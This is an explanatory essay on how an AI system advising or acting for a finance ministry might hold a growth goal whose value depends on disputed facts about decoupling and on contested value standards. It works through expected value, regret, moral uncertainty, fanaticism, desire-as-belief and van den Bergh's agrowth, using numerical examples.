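# How AI systems should hold goals whose value depends on unsettled empirical disputes

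## Goals whose worth depends on disputed facts

Some goals are worth pursuing only if a disputed factual claim is true. The main example is economic growth, a rise in gross domestic product (GDP), which is the market value of what an economy produces in a year. Governments pursue growth because they expect it to make people better off. Whether it does on balance depends partly on whether economies can grow while their environmental damage falls fast enough, and researchers disagree about that. It also depends on how much weight income should get relative to nature, which data alone may never settle. An AI system with growth as its goal takes a side in both disputes, whether or not its makers meant it to.

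Suppose a finance ministry instructs an AI system helping with the budget to promote growth. In a mild version, the system only advises, ranking tax and spending plans by their likely effect on GDP, and ministers choose among them. In a stronger version, it acts for the ministry, for example by awarding investment grants, and an official reviews the results once a quarter. The instruction is easy to understand in both versions. But a system capable of following it well can also read the literature on growth and the environment, where careful people disagree. It then has to decide what to do with a goal that may or may not be worth having.

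Some governments already use AI in public finance and administration. In 2022, South Korea introduced dBrain+, a public finance system that uses AI to analyse economic and fiscal data in real time, according to the OECD. Russia's finance ministry uses AI to examine spending requests and forecast revenue, according to Голубничая's *От тестов к практике* ("From tests to practice", 2026). The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in formal terms, making a National Artificial Intelligence System an advisory member of the Council of Ministers, and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*). A later Dubai Media Office notice describes a two-year move to "agentic" AI in government operations, meaning AI that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The cabinet's secretary-general,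 Maryam Al Hammadi, insists that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). The reshuffle announcement lists the AI system's duties but does not give it an economic objective.

Researchers who train a model to run an economy have to write the objective down. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, designed a setup in which a small language model sets policy in six simulated economies. At each turn the model sees the state of the economy and picks a policy lever and a magnitude, and the simulator then moves the economy on by one period. The reward comes from a loss that adds up squared misses:

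$$L_t = \sum_{h}\sum_{j} w_j\,(y_{t+h,j} - y_j^{*})^2$$

Here $y_{t+h,j}$ is the value of variable $j$ at $h$ periods ahead, $y_j^{*}$ is its target, and $w_j$ is the weight on missing it. The targets vary with the simulator and cover inflation, output, unemployment and consumption, but not emissions. Leaving out emissions is reasonable for the paper's test of whether a language model can stabilise an economy, which is also a different task from raising output. But the weights are a judgement about what matters, and under these weights environmental damage could not directly lower the model's score.

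### Means, ends and two kinds of uncertainty

A final end is valued for itself, while a means is valued for what it brings about. Economic growth is, on most views, a means, because people want it for the health, security, schooling and free time they expect it to pay for. The value of a means depends on whether it has the expected effects, which is not true of a final end. If growth stopped making people better off, someone who wanted it for the sake of their welfare would have no reason left to pursue it. The ministry's instruction leaves that reason out, so a system that took it at face value and treated growth as a final end would go on promoting growth even after it stopped making people better off.

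An agent can be unsure about the worth of such a goal in two ways. It may not know how the world is or what an action would cause, which is factual uncertainty, or it may not know how good or bad a given outcome is, which is evaluative uncertainty. In practice the two occur together, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, isolate the second by imagining a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know everything relevant about what the tax would do, including that it would make people alive now worse off, slow climate change, and on balance make people in the future better off. They still don't know whether to impose it, because more forecasting can't tell them how to weigh future people's interests against those of the living.

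In the real dispute over growth, people are also uncertain about the facts, which that example treats as known. MacAskill and colleagues accept that an agent can face moral and factual uncertainty at once, though to keep their analysis simple they mostly assume that the facts are known.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that questions about how good an outcome is always have an answer to be uncertain about. His example is Sartre's student, who must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother, and who would find the choice just as hard if he could predict exactly what each course would achieve. Wang holds that the two options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equal. The usual test is to improve one of them slightly. If the options had been equal, the student would now prefer the improved one, so if he still has no preference,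 they were not equal. Income and nature may sometimes be incommensurable too, in which case there is no correct rate of exchange between them for an AI system to find. Wang acknowledges that some philosophers disagree and attribute the difficulty to ignorance.

A value standard is a rule for scoring outcomes, such as one that gives most weight to income or to the environment. People can be unsure which standard to use, or they can be quite sure and disagree with each other.

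### Credence, expected value and regret

A credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim. Credences matter because an agent that must act now cannot wait to be certain, and the orthodox way of acting on them is to maximise expected value. For each option, take every outcome it might lead to, multiply the value of that outcome by its probability, and add up the results:

$$EV(A) = \sum_{O} P(O \mid A)\,V(O)$$

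The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the rule with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then drug A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have an expected value of 0 because each is equally likely to cure or kill. She should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would do better. An agent with incomplete information sometimes ought to choose an option it would never choose with full information, and a middling policy on growth might be right for the same reason.

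Regret is how much worse a choice does in a given case than the best available choice would have done. If the doctor prescribes A, her regret is 10 whichever of the other drugs is the cure. If she prescribes B, her regret is 0 if B is the cure and 200 if it is the poison. Regret can be calculated without probabilities, which makes it attractive to people who distrust the available ones.

Such distrust is often fair. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study, describes deep uncertainty as existing when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities to use in it, or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these is enough. The growth dispute plausibly involves all three, and the study uses global sustainable development to demonstrate its methods. It charts possible futures by how fast the world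 economy grows and how fast environmental damage decouples from that growth. It scores the same strategies by several measures of success, including one for development in the global North and one called "World Green".

*The Limits to Growth*, an early 1970s report for the Club of Rome, used a computer model to argue that the world would soon run out of natural resources unless it slowed their use. Sceptics replied that technology had overcome every such shortage since Malthus. Scientific American treats the dispute as a perfect example of how standard tools of analysis fail to mediate such debates. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argued that predictions made under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. An AI adviser that gives ministers a single GDP forecast and a single recommendation would be open to the same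 criticism.

### What the two sides of the growth dispute believe

Decoupling is the separation of environmental damage from economic activity. It is relative when damage grows more slowly than the economy, and absolute when damage falls while the economy grows. If output rises by 3% in a year, a 1% rise in emissions is relative decoupling and a 1% fall is absolute. Even absolute decoupling may be too slow, because harm can build up in the meantime. Emissions take about seventy years to halve if they fall by 1% a year, and about ten if they fall by 7% a year.

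Green growth is the view that economic growth can continue while environmental damage falls fast enough. Degrowth is the view that rich economies should plan to use less energy and material, and accept that output may shrink. Agrowth is the view that policymakers should be indifferent to GDP and aim directly at welfare and the environment. Supporters of green growth and degrowth disagree about how fast growth can be decoupled from environmental damage, and usually about values as well.

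### A worked example

The ministry's AI system can *push* (promote growth), *hedge* (promote growth under an emissions cap, with regular reviews) or *restrain* (hold growth back). Decoupling will turn out to be either fast (fast enough to keep the damage within bounds) or slow. The options are judged by either an income standard or an environment standard, each named for what it weights most. The table scores each option from 0 to 100 in each of the four resulting cases. The scores are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

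| Option | Fast decoupling, income standard | Fast decoupling, environment standard | Slow decoupling, income standard | Slow decoupling, environment standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Hedge | 80 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Restrain | 30 | 60 | 45 | 70 |

With slow decoupling, push does slightly worse than restrain even by the income standard, assuming that floods, heat and failed harvests eventually reduce incomes too. With fast decoupling, push beats restrain even by the environment standard, because a growing economy can afford to replace its dirty power stations sooner. Each standard's scores therefore depend partly on what the other standard measures. If decoupling is slow and the environment standard is right, push scores 0 and restrain scores 70, so push's regret is 70.

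This comparison covers only push and restrain, with *p* as the credence in fast decoupling. By the income standard, the expected value of push is 100*p* + 40(1 − *p*), or 40 + 60*p*, and that of restrain is 30*p* + 45(1 − *p*), or 45 − 15*p*. Push has the higher expected value when 75*p* is greater than 5, so *p* must exceed one fifteenth, or about 7%.

By the environment standard, push has an expected value of 80*p*, and restrain has 60*p* + 70(1 − *p*), or 70 − 10*p*. Push now has the higher expected value only if 90*p* > 70, which means *p* must exceed seven ninths, about 78%.

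Both standards favour restrain when the chance of fast decoupling is below 7%, and both favour push when it is above 78%. In those ranges, people who agree on the chance can agree on the policy without examining their values. Between 7% and 78%, the choice of policy depends on which standard they use. For example, two advisers who have read the same studies might both put the chance at 50%. The one who uses the income standard gets 70 for push and 37.5 for restrain, and so recommends push to the ministry. The one who uses the environment standard gets 40 for push and 65 for restrain, and so recommends restrain.

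Two advisers who both use the environment standard will disagree about policy if one has a credence of 90% and the other 50%, though a better study might bring them to agree. An adviser who uses the income standard and has a credence of only 10% will favour push, as will one who uses the environment standard and has a credence of 90%, even though they agree about neither the facts nor the values. Knowing which policy someone supports therefore reveals little about why they support it, and an AI system that tried to infer a ministry's values from its policies could easily get them wrong.

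The band between 7% and 78% also limits how much research can affect the choice between push and restrain. A discovery that moved everyone's credence from 20% to 70% would be a major event in environmental economics, but it would not change that choice for anyone sure of their standard, because both figures fall within the band. The value of information, the expected gain from learning something before choosing, depends on whether the information could move credence across a threshold.

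The same analysis applies under deep uncertainty, when an agent's evidence is too thin or too mixed to support one probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common way of representing such an agent, which is to give it a set of probabilities. Suppose the ministry's system can only place the credence in fast decoupling somewhere between 30% and 90%. By the income standard, push beats restrain throughout that range, so the imprecision doesn't matter. By the environment standard, the ranking reverses at 78%, so the system can't tell which policy is better. How much the ministry should worry about the quality of its forecasts therefore depends on what it values.

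The exact thresholds deserve no weight. If push scored 20 instead of 0 in the worst case for it, the environment threshold would drop from 78% to about 71%. The general pattern survives such changes. When two standards set different thresholds, there is a range of credences where agreement on the facts doesn't produce agreement on the goal. The calculation compares scores only within a standard, so doubling every score in the two environment columns would leave both thresholds unchanged. An agent unsure which standard to use has to compare scores across standards somehow, which is much harder.

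The worth of other goals besides growth also depends on disputed facts. Sharing donor livers across a wider area, a case Wang discusses, gives very sick patients in badly served regions a better chance, but its worth depends on how many deaths the longer journeys cause and how many deaths regional fairness could justify. Raising the minimum wage is good for low-paid workers if few of them lose their jobs, but people disagree about how many would and how to weigh those losses against everyone else's gains. The value of screening healthy people for cancer depends on how many of the tumours it finds would ever have caused harm, and on how to weigh a life saved against needless operations.

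### Five views

There are five main views on how an AI system should hold a goal like this.

1. The system should assign credences to the factual claims and to the value standards alike, and promote growth when doing so has the highest expected value over all of them together.
2. It should hold only final ends, such as human welfare and a liveable environment, and treat growth as a means to drop or take up as the evidence changes.
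3. Since nobody can defend precise credences here, it should choose a robust strategy, one with small regret across many plausible futures and several value standards.
4. It should leave the judgement about growth to the people with the authority to make it, work within what they decide, and go back to them when their instructions run out.
5. It should hold no goal about growth at all, and should confine itself to helping people understand the facts, the values at stake and the likely results of each choice.

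## Weighing facts and values in one expected value

A Bayesian agent holds credences and revises them as evidence comes in. It can treat the question of how much nature matters in much the same way as the question of how fast emissions will fall. It gives a credence to each factual state and another to each value standard, and weights every score by both when it works out an option's expected value:

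$$EV(A) = \sum_{s}\sum_{v} P(s)\,P(v)\,V_v(A, s)$$

Here $s$ runs over the factual states, $v$ runs over the value standards, and $V_v(A, s)$ is the score of option $A$ in state $s$ under standard $v$.

Suppose the ministry's system gives each of the two standards a credence of one half, and let *p* again be its credence in fast decoupling. Push averages 90 across the two standards if decoupling is fast and 20 if it is slow, so its expected value is 20 + 70*p*. The expected value of hedge is 55 + 22.5*p*, and that of restrain is 57.5 − 12.5*p*. Push has the highest expected value when *p* is above about 74%, restrain when *p* is below about 7%, and hedge in between.

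A system that holds its goal this way can change its choice as evidence arrives, without any official rewriting its instructions. At a credence of 50% the system hedges, since hedge scores 66.25 and push 55. If a new study reports findings that are four times as likely under fast decoupling as under slow, Bayes' rule raises *p* to 80%, and push overtakes hedge by 76 to 73. If instead two independent studies each favour slow decoupling by four to one, *p* falls to about 6% and the system holds growth back. A system simply ordered to promote growth would have pushed in all of these cases.

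The credence in the value standards matters just as much as the credence in the facts:

| Credence in the income standard | Restrain is best | Hedge is best | Push is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | *p* below 57% | 57% to 91% | above 91% |
| 25% | *p* below 32% | 32% to 83% | above 83% |
| 50% | *p* below 7% | 7% to 74% | above 74% |
| 75% | never | up to 63% | above 63% |
| 100% | never | up to 50% | above 50% |

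In this example, hedge has a higher expected value than restrain whenever the credence in fast decoupling and the credence in the income standard add up to more than four sevenths. An adviser who loses some confidence in fast decoupling and gains as much in the income standard therefore has no reason to switch between the two options.

### Why not follow the likelier standard?

On contested questions, an agent is rarely justified in being sure enough of its values to avoid this arithmetic. MacAskill and colleagues point out that ethics is hard, that equally thoughtful people disagree about it, and that people are overconfident about nearly everything. In the research they cite, people who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time.

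The system could also admit its doubts but act on whichever standard it finds likelier, a policy philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Say it has a credence of 51% in the income standard and 60% in fast decoupling. Push then scores 76 to hedge's 72 by the income standard, and 48 to hedge's 65 by the environment standard. My Favourite Theory recommends push, which risks losing 17 points to gain 4 when the two standards are almost equally likely. The policy also depends on how finely the system divides up the theories. If "the income standard" is really a family of twenty standards with slightly different weights, the system may have a credence of only a few per cent in its favourite, which would still determine its choice.

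In *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue against this policy and against choosing the option most likely to be right. They argue that an agent should consider both how probable each moral theory is and how much is at stake under it. Their rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness across theories, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given theory.

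A medical case in MacAskill and colleagues' book illustrates the rule. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and splitting it would bring both to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Giving the whole vial to either patient therefore has an expected choiceworthiness of 50, while splitting it has 73.5. Susan knows that splitting is slightly wrong on both theories, but it still seems reckless for her to do anything else.

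### The coin in the sealed box

*Moral uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment, represents a morally uncertain AI as an agent whose utility function (its rule for scoring outcomes) varies between possible worlds. Cake might be worth €8 to it if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. Such an agent has a motive to study political history, because it would learn how much cake is worth to it.

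Now let the utility function depend on a fair quantum coin that someone flipped inside a sealed box and then destroyed with explosives. Heads makes $U_1$ the right function and tails makes $U_2$ right. If the agent believes it can never learn how the coin landed, it will behave from then on exactly as if it were certain of a single function:

$$0.5\,U_1 + 0.5\,U_2$$

Arbital concludes that moral uncertainty functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it.

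The ministry's system risks being the second kind of agent. It will update its credence in fast decoupling with every emissions inventory, but it will keep its even split between income and nature unless its designers have settled what would count as evidence about values. If nothing would, the system has a fixed objective, half income and half environment, and calling it humble about values is inaccurate. The weights could be good, but somebody chose them, and they will be as hard to change as an order to promote growth would have been.

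Designers can avoid this by tying the right standard to something observable, such as what citizens would endorse after long deliberation. Surveys, citizens' assemblies and good arguments then all count as evidence about the standard, and the system has a reason to seek them out. But this definition commits designers to a disputable claim about what makes a value standard correct. A philosopher who thinks a forest's worth doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it would reject the definition, and would expect the system to become very confident in the wrong answer.

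### Points on different scales

The calculation has so far treated one point under the income standard as equal to one point under the environment standard, but nothing in the standards justifies that. Whoever sets the scale can change the policy even if every credence stays the same. Doubling every environment score makes no difference to an adviser who uses only one standard, but for a system with equal credence in the two standards, it raises the threshold for push from 74% to 80% and the threshold for restrain from 7% to 24%.

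MacAskill and colleagues treat this as one of the most serious problems for their approach. They recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness only when two conditions hold. First, the size of the differences between options must be meaningful within each theory, as the size of temperature differences is on the Celsius scale. Second, a difference under one theory must have a definite size relative to a difference under another. Some philosophers think the second condition never holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three attempts to show that it can.

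One attempt is to find a shared unit in something both standards value. If both give weight to human health, and their disagreement doesn't affect how much a year of healthy life is worth, that year can serve as the unit. This is promising for growth, where most parties value health, but it would be less useful between theories with nothing in common. A second attempt holds that every theory places options on one universal scale of choiceworthiness. Critics reply that a theory's numbers may only be a convenient way of writing down its rankings, in which case the theories have no common quantity to disagree about.

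The third attempt gives each theory equal weight by rescaling its scores. Ted Lockhart proposed making the gap between the best and worst available options the same for every theory. In the worked example, with 60% credence in fast decoupling and equal credence in the two standards, his rule clearly favours hedge: after rescaling each gap to 1, hedge scores 0.95, push 0.5 and restrain 0.47. But if parliament rules out restrain, which the system wasn't going to choose anyway, push and hedge tie because the two standards rank them in opposite orders. The slightest lean towards the income standard then makes the rule choose push. According to the encyclopedia, a rule that treats each choice in isolation like this can lead an agent through a series of decisions that is worse than some alternative on every theory it takes seriously. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead equalise the variance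 over all possible options, so the result doesn't depend on which options are available, but this requires some way of measuring the set of all possible options.

Where theories only rank options, an agent can treat them as voters. In a Borda count, an option gets one point from a theory for each option the theory ranks lower, and the agent weights the points by its credence in the theory. Hedge also wins this vote at 60%, since the income standard ranks it second and the environment standard ranks it first. The method needs no common scale, but it ignores how much is at stake under each theory, and accounting for those stakes was the reason for preferring expected choiceworthiness.

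Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, distrusts all such exchange rates. In his example, a system adds together total and average wellbeing. A weighting that looks sensible for today's population could let the total far outweigh the average if technology allowed a much larger population. A fixed rate between income and nature could fail in the same way, since a price for wetlands that deters a developer today might be trivial in an economy ten times the size. Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. They could instead use partial orderings, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or credences, such as 70% that one outcome is better and 30% that the other is. Either approach would make the system's doubts visible, but the system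 would still need a way to choose when its doubts covered every option and a decision was due, as with a budget.

### When one standard swamps the rest

Even with a perfect common scale, one extreme standard can decide the total. Suppose that the system is 99% confident that decoupling will be fast, and gives a credence of 1% to a third standard. On this standard, pushing growth under slow decoupling would be a moral catastrophe that loses a million points, and the options are otherwise equally good. Without this standard, push leads hedge by about 12 points. Including it subtracts 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 100 points, from push, so hedge wins because of a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Someone could add an equally extreme standard in favor of push, on which delaying growth would deprive all later generations of vast wealth. The policy would then depend on the ratio of two tiny credences that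 nobody knows how to estimate.

Accepting such verdicts is known as fanaticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out two common ways to avoid it, and both have problems. An agent can ignore probabilities below some threshold, but any threshold looks arbitrary, and small risks add up. If a system ignored one-in-ten-thousand risks and made ten thousand grant decisions a year, each with that chance of disaster, it would cause about one disaster a year. The agent can instead cap how good or bad an outcome can be. But near the cap, saving one more person counts for less because the agent has already saved others, which seems wrong to most people who think about it.

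There is also a direct argument for giving weight to long shots. Suppose one option gives a sure benefit to one person picked at random from a million, and another gives a one-in-a-million chance of a slightly larger benefit to all of them. Each person has a better prospect under the second option, so it's hard to see who could complain about choosing it. Yet that choice gives up a certain benefit for one that almost certainly won't occur. Opponents of fanaticism have their own proofs, which show that a fanatical agent will sometimes accept a loss to avoid information. The dispute is open, and an AI system that maximises expected value over many standards has taken the fanatical side unless its designers put in a limit.

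### Whether doubts about values should guide action at all

Some philosophers reject the analogy between factual and moral uncertainty. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, compares a driver who habitually runs red lights with a meat-eater who is unsure whether eating meat is wrong. The driver knows that people matter but not whether she will hit one, whereas the meat-eater is unsure how much cows matter, though he knows that one died for his dinner. Weatherson thinks the driver acts wrongly even if she never harms anyone, but that if eating meat is permissible, the meat-eater's doubts give him no reason to stop. He argues that hedging against being wrong about morality requires wanting to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He calls that motive a fetish, because a good person cares about suffering and fairness themselves.

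Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues from blame that moral uncertainty does not affect how people ought to act. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her brother. A speaker has since led him to give 10% credence to the view that teaching women to drive is gravely wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough on that view, Bob would maximize expected choiceworthiness by breaking his promise. Harman thinks that he should teach her, and that Sue could rightly resent him if he refused. More generally, if people ought to act on their moral credences, then someone certain of a vicious moral view acts as he ought when he follows it, and is blameless. Harman denies that false moral views excuse anyone in this way.

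Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, answers that the relevant probabilities are what he calls epistemic probabilities, which can differ from the credences anyone happens to have. He puts the epistemic probability of the speaker's view at about zero, so Bob gets no licence from having found the speech persuasive. Sepielli also argues that an agent who doesn't know which standard is right can't follow the instruction to act on the right one. It can only try its best, which requires considering how likely each standard is to be right. On the charge of fetishism, MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person can care about both suffering and getting morality right, and would be worse for caring about only one.

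Sepielli's point about following instructions seems decisive for an AI system, because a designer can't write "weigh income and nature correctly" into a program without knowing the correct weights. Arguments about blame also have less force when the question is what procedure to build. But Bob's case is still a fair warning, because a language model learns from a wide range of human writing, some of it vile. A system that turned the prevalence of a view into a credence would be in Bob's position thousands of times over. The formula doesn't determine which standards deserve any weight, so someone has to decide that.

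Weatherson also limits his argument against playing safe to cases where one option is morally risky and the other is not. He observes that public policy is rarely like that, because a legislator who bans meat takes a moral risk as well. The ministry has no morally safe option either, since push, hedge and restrain all carry moral risks.

An agent unsure about values may also be unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness, or how to handle that doubt, and so on in a regress. Weatherson considers this regress fatal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Trammell showed that, under moderately strong assumptions, the competing rules agree at some level on how to rank the options, so the agent can stop there.

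### When facts and values move together

The formula at the start of this section has a flaw that is easier to repair. It multiplies the credence in a factual state by the credence in a value standard, which is legitimate only if the two are independent. Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* shows what goes wrong when they are not. An honest angel who knows what is good hands Heloise a box and tells her that something good will happen if she opens it. The box holds either an azzip or a buzzip. On one theory of value, releasing an azzip scores +1 and releasing a buzzip scores −2, and on the other the scores are reversed. Heloise thinks both theories equally likely, and so both creatures equally likely. If she multiplies her credences as though they were independent, she gets −0.5 for opening the box under each theory, so she leaves it shut even though she is certain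 that opening it would be good.

The repair is to use the probability of each state given the standard under consideration, and given the option too:

$$EV(A) = \sum_{v} P(v) \sum_{s} P(s \mid v, A)\,V_v(A, s)$$

If the first theory is right, the angel must have packed an azzip, so opening the box scores +1. If the second is right, the box holds a buzzip, and opening it also scores +1. The same formula gives −2 for an identical box from an honest devil. Podgorski argues that views like Weatherson's and Harman's can't make this repair, because they use only the agent's factual credences, which are the same for both boxes. They must recommend either opening both or leaving both shut. The best defense of these views is that a decent person shouldn't be moved by bare assurances of goodness.

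This dependence could plausibly arise in public finance. Suppose the system trusts citizens to be roughly right about values and thinks that citizens who prize nature will pay for clean technology. It might then put the chance of fast decoupling at 90% if the environment standard is right and 54% if the income standard is. With equal credence in the standards, its overall credence in fast decoupling is 72%. Hedge then beats push by 71.2 to 70.4 under the simple formula, but push beats hedge by 72.2 to 71.65 under the repaired one. The margins are small, but the recommendation changes even though the overall credences in the facts and the values stay the same.

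### Storing "growth is good" as a belief

A simpler design would give the system a single belief, "growth is good", and make the strength of its drive towards growth equal its credence in that belief. The philosopher David Lewis argued against the general form of this idea in *Desire as belief* (1988) and *Desire as belief II* (1996). He was defending Hume's view that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act, against opponents who hold that to want something just is to believe it good.

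Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, lays out the argument in steps. Let A be a proposition, such as "the growth plan goes ahead", and let A° be the proposition that A is good. $V(A)$ is how much the agent wants A, and $C$ is the agent's credence.

1. Desire as belief: the agent wants A exactly as much as it believes A good, so $V(A) = C(A°)$.
2. The same must hold after the agent learns that A is true, so its desire for A is then $C(A° \mid A)$.
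3. Invariance: learning that A is true doesn't change how much the agent wants A to be true.
4. Therefore $C(A° \mid A) = C(A°)$. Whether the plan goes ahead and whether it is good must be independent in the agent's mind, and must stay so whatever it learns.

Ordinary learning breaks that independence. Suppose a system starts with independent credences of ½ in A and ½ in A°. Each of the four possibilities (adopted and good, adopted and bad, rejected and good, rejected and bad) then has a credence of ¼. An auditor now reports that the ministry has either adopted the plan or passed up a good one, which means that A or A° is true. This eliminates "rejected and bad" and leaves the other three at ⅓ each. The credence that the plan is good rises to ⅔, but the credence that it is good given that it is adopted stays at ½. A system whose drive tracked the first credence would now want the plan more,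 even though the report gave it no reason to think that adopting the plan would turn out better than it had expected.

Huw Price's repair sets desire equal to the second number, $V(A) = C(A° \mid A)$. In the example it stays at ½ throughout, as it should. Learning A can't change it, because it already assumes A. Lewis replied that this formula amounts to the claim that all rational agents ultimately want the same objective good, which he thought a much stronger doctrine than the one under discussion. Campbell answers that each agent could have its own measure of a good outcome. He also contends that Lewis's argument begs the question, since anyone who accepts desire as belief must treat A° as conditional on A from the start. He grants that Lewis could reply with an earlier result, that no proposition's probability can always equal a given conditional probability, but notes that philosophers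 dispute it.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, separate claims about how the world is from claims about what is valuable. If the two kinds of claim are independent, and the agent learns only plain facts, then desire as belief and invariance can both hold. If they are correlated, invariance loses its appeal, because learning about the world then also gives the agent evidence about value, which ought to change what it wants. For example, if a ministry is known for adopting only good plans, learning that it has adopted a plan is a reason to think better of that plan.

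In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) says that neither side needs the desire-as-belief thesis. On his account, a rational person wants a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, which depends on both how good it might be and how likely it is to be good. This fits standard decision theory and is what the repaired formula calculates. Counting how good a thing might be matters because Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, find that every version of desire as belief with only two levels of goodness fails, even without Lewis's invariance premise. They also find that this premise conflicts with the decision theory Lewis assumed.

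If a system holds "growth is good" as a single yes-or-no claim, its credence in the claim doesn't reflect how good or bad growth would be. Suppose the claim means "push does better than restrain", which in the worked example is true under both standards if decoupling is fast and false under both if it is slow. With *p* at 70%, the system's credence in the claim is 70%, and push leads restrain by about 20 points in expected value. If the worst case turns out to be ten times as bad, so that push trails restrain there by 700 points instead of 70, the credence is still 70%, but push now trails by about 74 points in expected value. A system that had stored only the belief would keep promoting growth. To notice the change, it would need to keep the scores under each standard and the credences behind them, and recalculate, whenever any of them changed, how good growth would be if the ministry pursued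 it.

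## Holding only the final end and treating growth as a means

Designers could avoid building in a judgement about growth by giving the system only the ends that growth is supposed to serve, such as human welfare and a liveable environment. The system might then favour a budget that raised GDP one year and one that lowered it the next, if each served those ends best at the time. It would still forecast GDP, because growth affects tax revenue, jobs and emissions, but it would not count a rise or fall in GDP as good or bad in itself.

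This position is agrowth, applied to an AI system instead of a whole society. Jeroen van den Bergh proposed agrowth in *Environment versus growth* (2011). His two main reasons are that GDP is a poor measure of welfare and that nobody knows whether growth can be made green.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP adds up what people pay for, which is closer to the cost of their activities than to the benefit. *Green Agrowth as a Third Option* (van den Bergh, 2015) gives the example of child care. When families start paying a company to look after their children, GDP rises, even though the children were already being cared for. GDP doesn't subtract the harm from pollution, but it does include spending on cleanup. GDP per person is also an average, so it can rise while most people gain nothing.

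He also offers a thought experiment. At 2% growth a year, GDP would be about 400 million times larger after a thousand years. Welfare can't increase that much, so it must eventually stop keeping pace with GDP. This doesn't show that it already has. For that he relies on happiness surveys, which suggest that in most Western countries happiness stopped rising somewhere between 1950 and 1970 while GDP kept growing.

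Van den Bergh (2018), in *Agrowth instead of anti- and pro-growth*, holds that nobody can definitively prove whether green growth is possible. Economic theory allows both outcomes. No country has yet adopted all the policies that would make its economy sustainable, so nobody has seen whether such an economy could keep growing.

His 2015 paper distinguishes four cases, according to whether green growth is feasible and whether GDP is a good indicator of welfare. Aiming for green growth is risk-free only if both are true. But he doesn't say how likely each case is, and a minister who thought the favourable one 95% likely could reasonably accept the risk of the other three.

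Van den Bergh wants governments to ignore GDP figures altogether, because people who see the figures will keep worrying about them. He also expects this to make economies steadier, since forecasts of low growth lead firms and households to cut spending, which helps cause low growth. An AI system that cares only about welfare has less reason to ignore GDP figures, because they are evidence about jobs and tax receipts, and an agent that can give evidence its proper weight gains nothing by ignoring it.

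### A growth target as a constraint

Van den Bergh's most general argument comes from the mathematics of optimisation. Let $X$ be the set of available policies, $W(x)$ the welfare that policy $x$ would produce, $G(x)$ the growth it would produce, and $g$ the growth rate a government insists on. Then

$$\max_{x \in X} W(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in X,\; G(x) \ge g} W(x)$$

Every policy that meets the growth requirement is also in the full set, so a search of the full set can't do worse. The requirement makes no difference if the best policy meets it anyway, and otherwise it lowers welfare. Raising $g$ rules out more policies, so a 3% target can never do better than a 2% one.

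In the worked example, let $W$ be the equally weighted average of the two standards, and suppose that only push meets the ministry's growth target. If the credence in fast decoupling is 80%, push is the best option, so the target causes no loss. At 50%, the target makes the system choose push (55) over hedge (66.25), a loss of about 11 points. At 5%, it makes the system choose push over restrain, a loss of about 33 points.

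The argument applies equally to a requirement that GDP stand still or shrink. Van den Bergh reports a calculation that, to keep warming to 2°C, emissions per unit of GDP must fall by 4.4% a year if income per person grows by 1.5% a year, and by 2.9% a year if it doesn't grow. Stopping growth would therefore reduce the required annual fall by about a third, and cleaner production would still have to achieve the rest. He asks whether supporters of degrowth would shrink the economy by 10%, 20% or 50%, and considers any answer arbitrary.

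### When a constraint helps

This inequality holds for every constraint, including ones that van den Bergh accepts. An emissions cap also limits the choice of policies, and in the diagrams in his 2018 article, an outcome is acceptable only if the environment gets no worse. If $W$ already gave environmental damage its proper weight, a cap could never improve on the best policy. People who still want a cap presumably doubt that policymakers will weigh the damage correctly.

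The same doubt can justify a growth requirement. A real system can't choose the policy with the highest welfare, only the one with the highest estimated welfare:

$$\hat{W}(x) = W(x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error in the estimate for policy $x$. Adding a constraint can't raise the estimated welfare of the system's choice, but it can raise the actual welfare.

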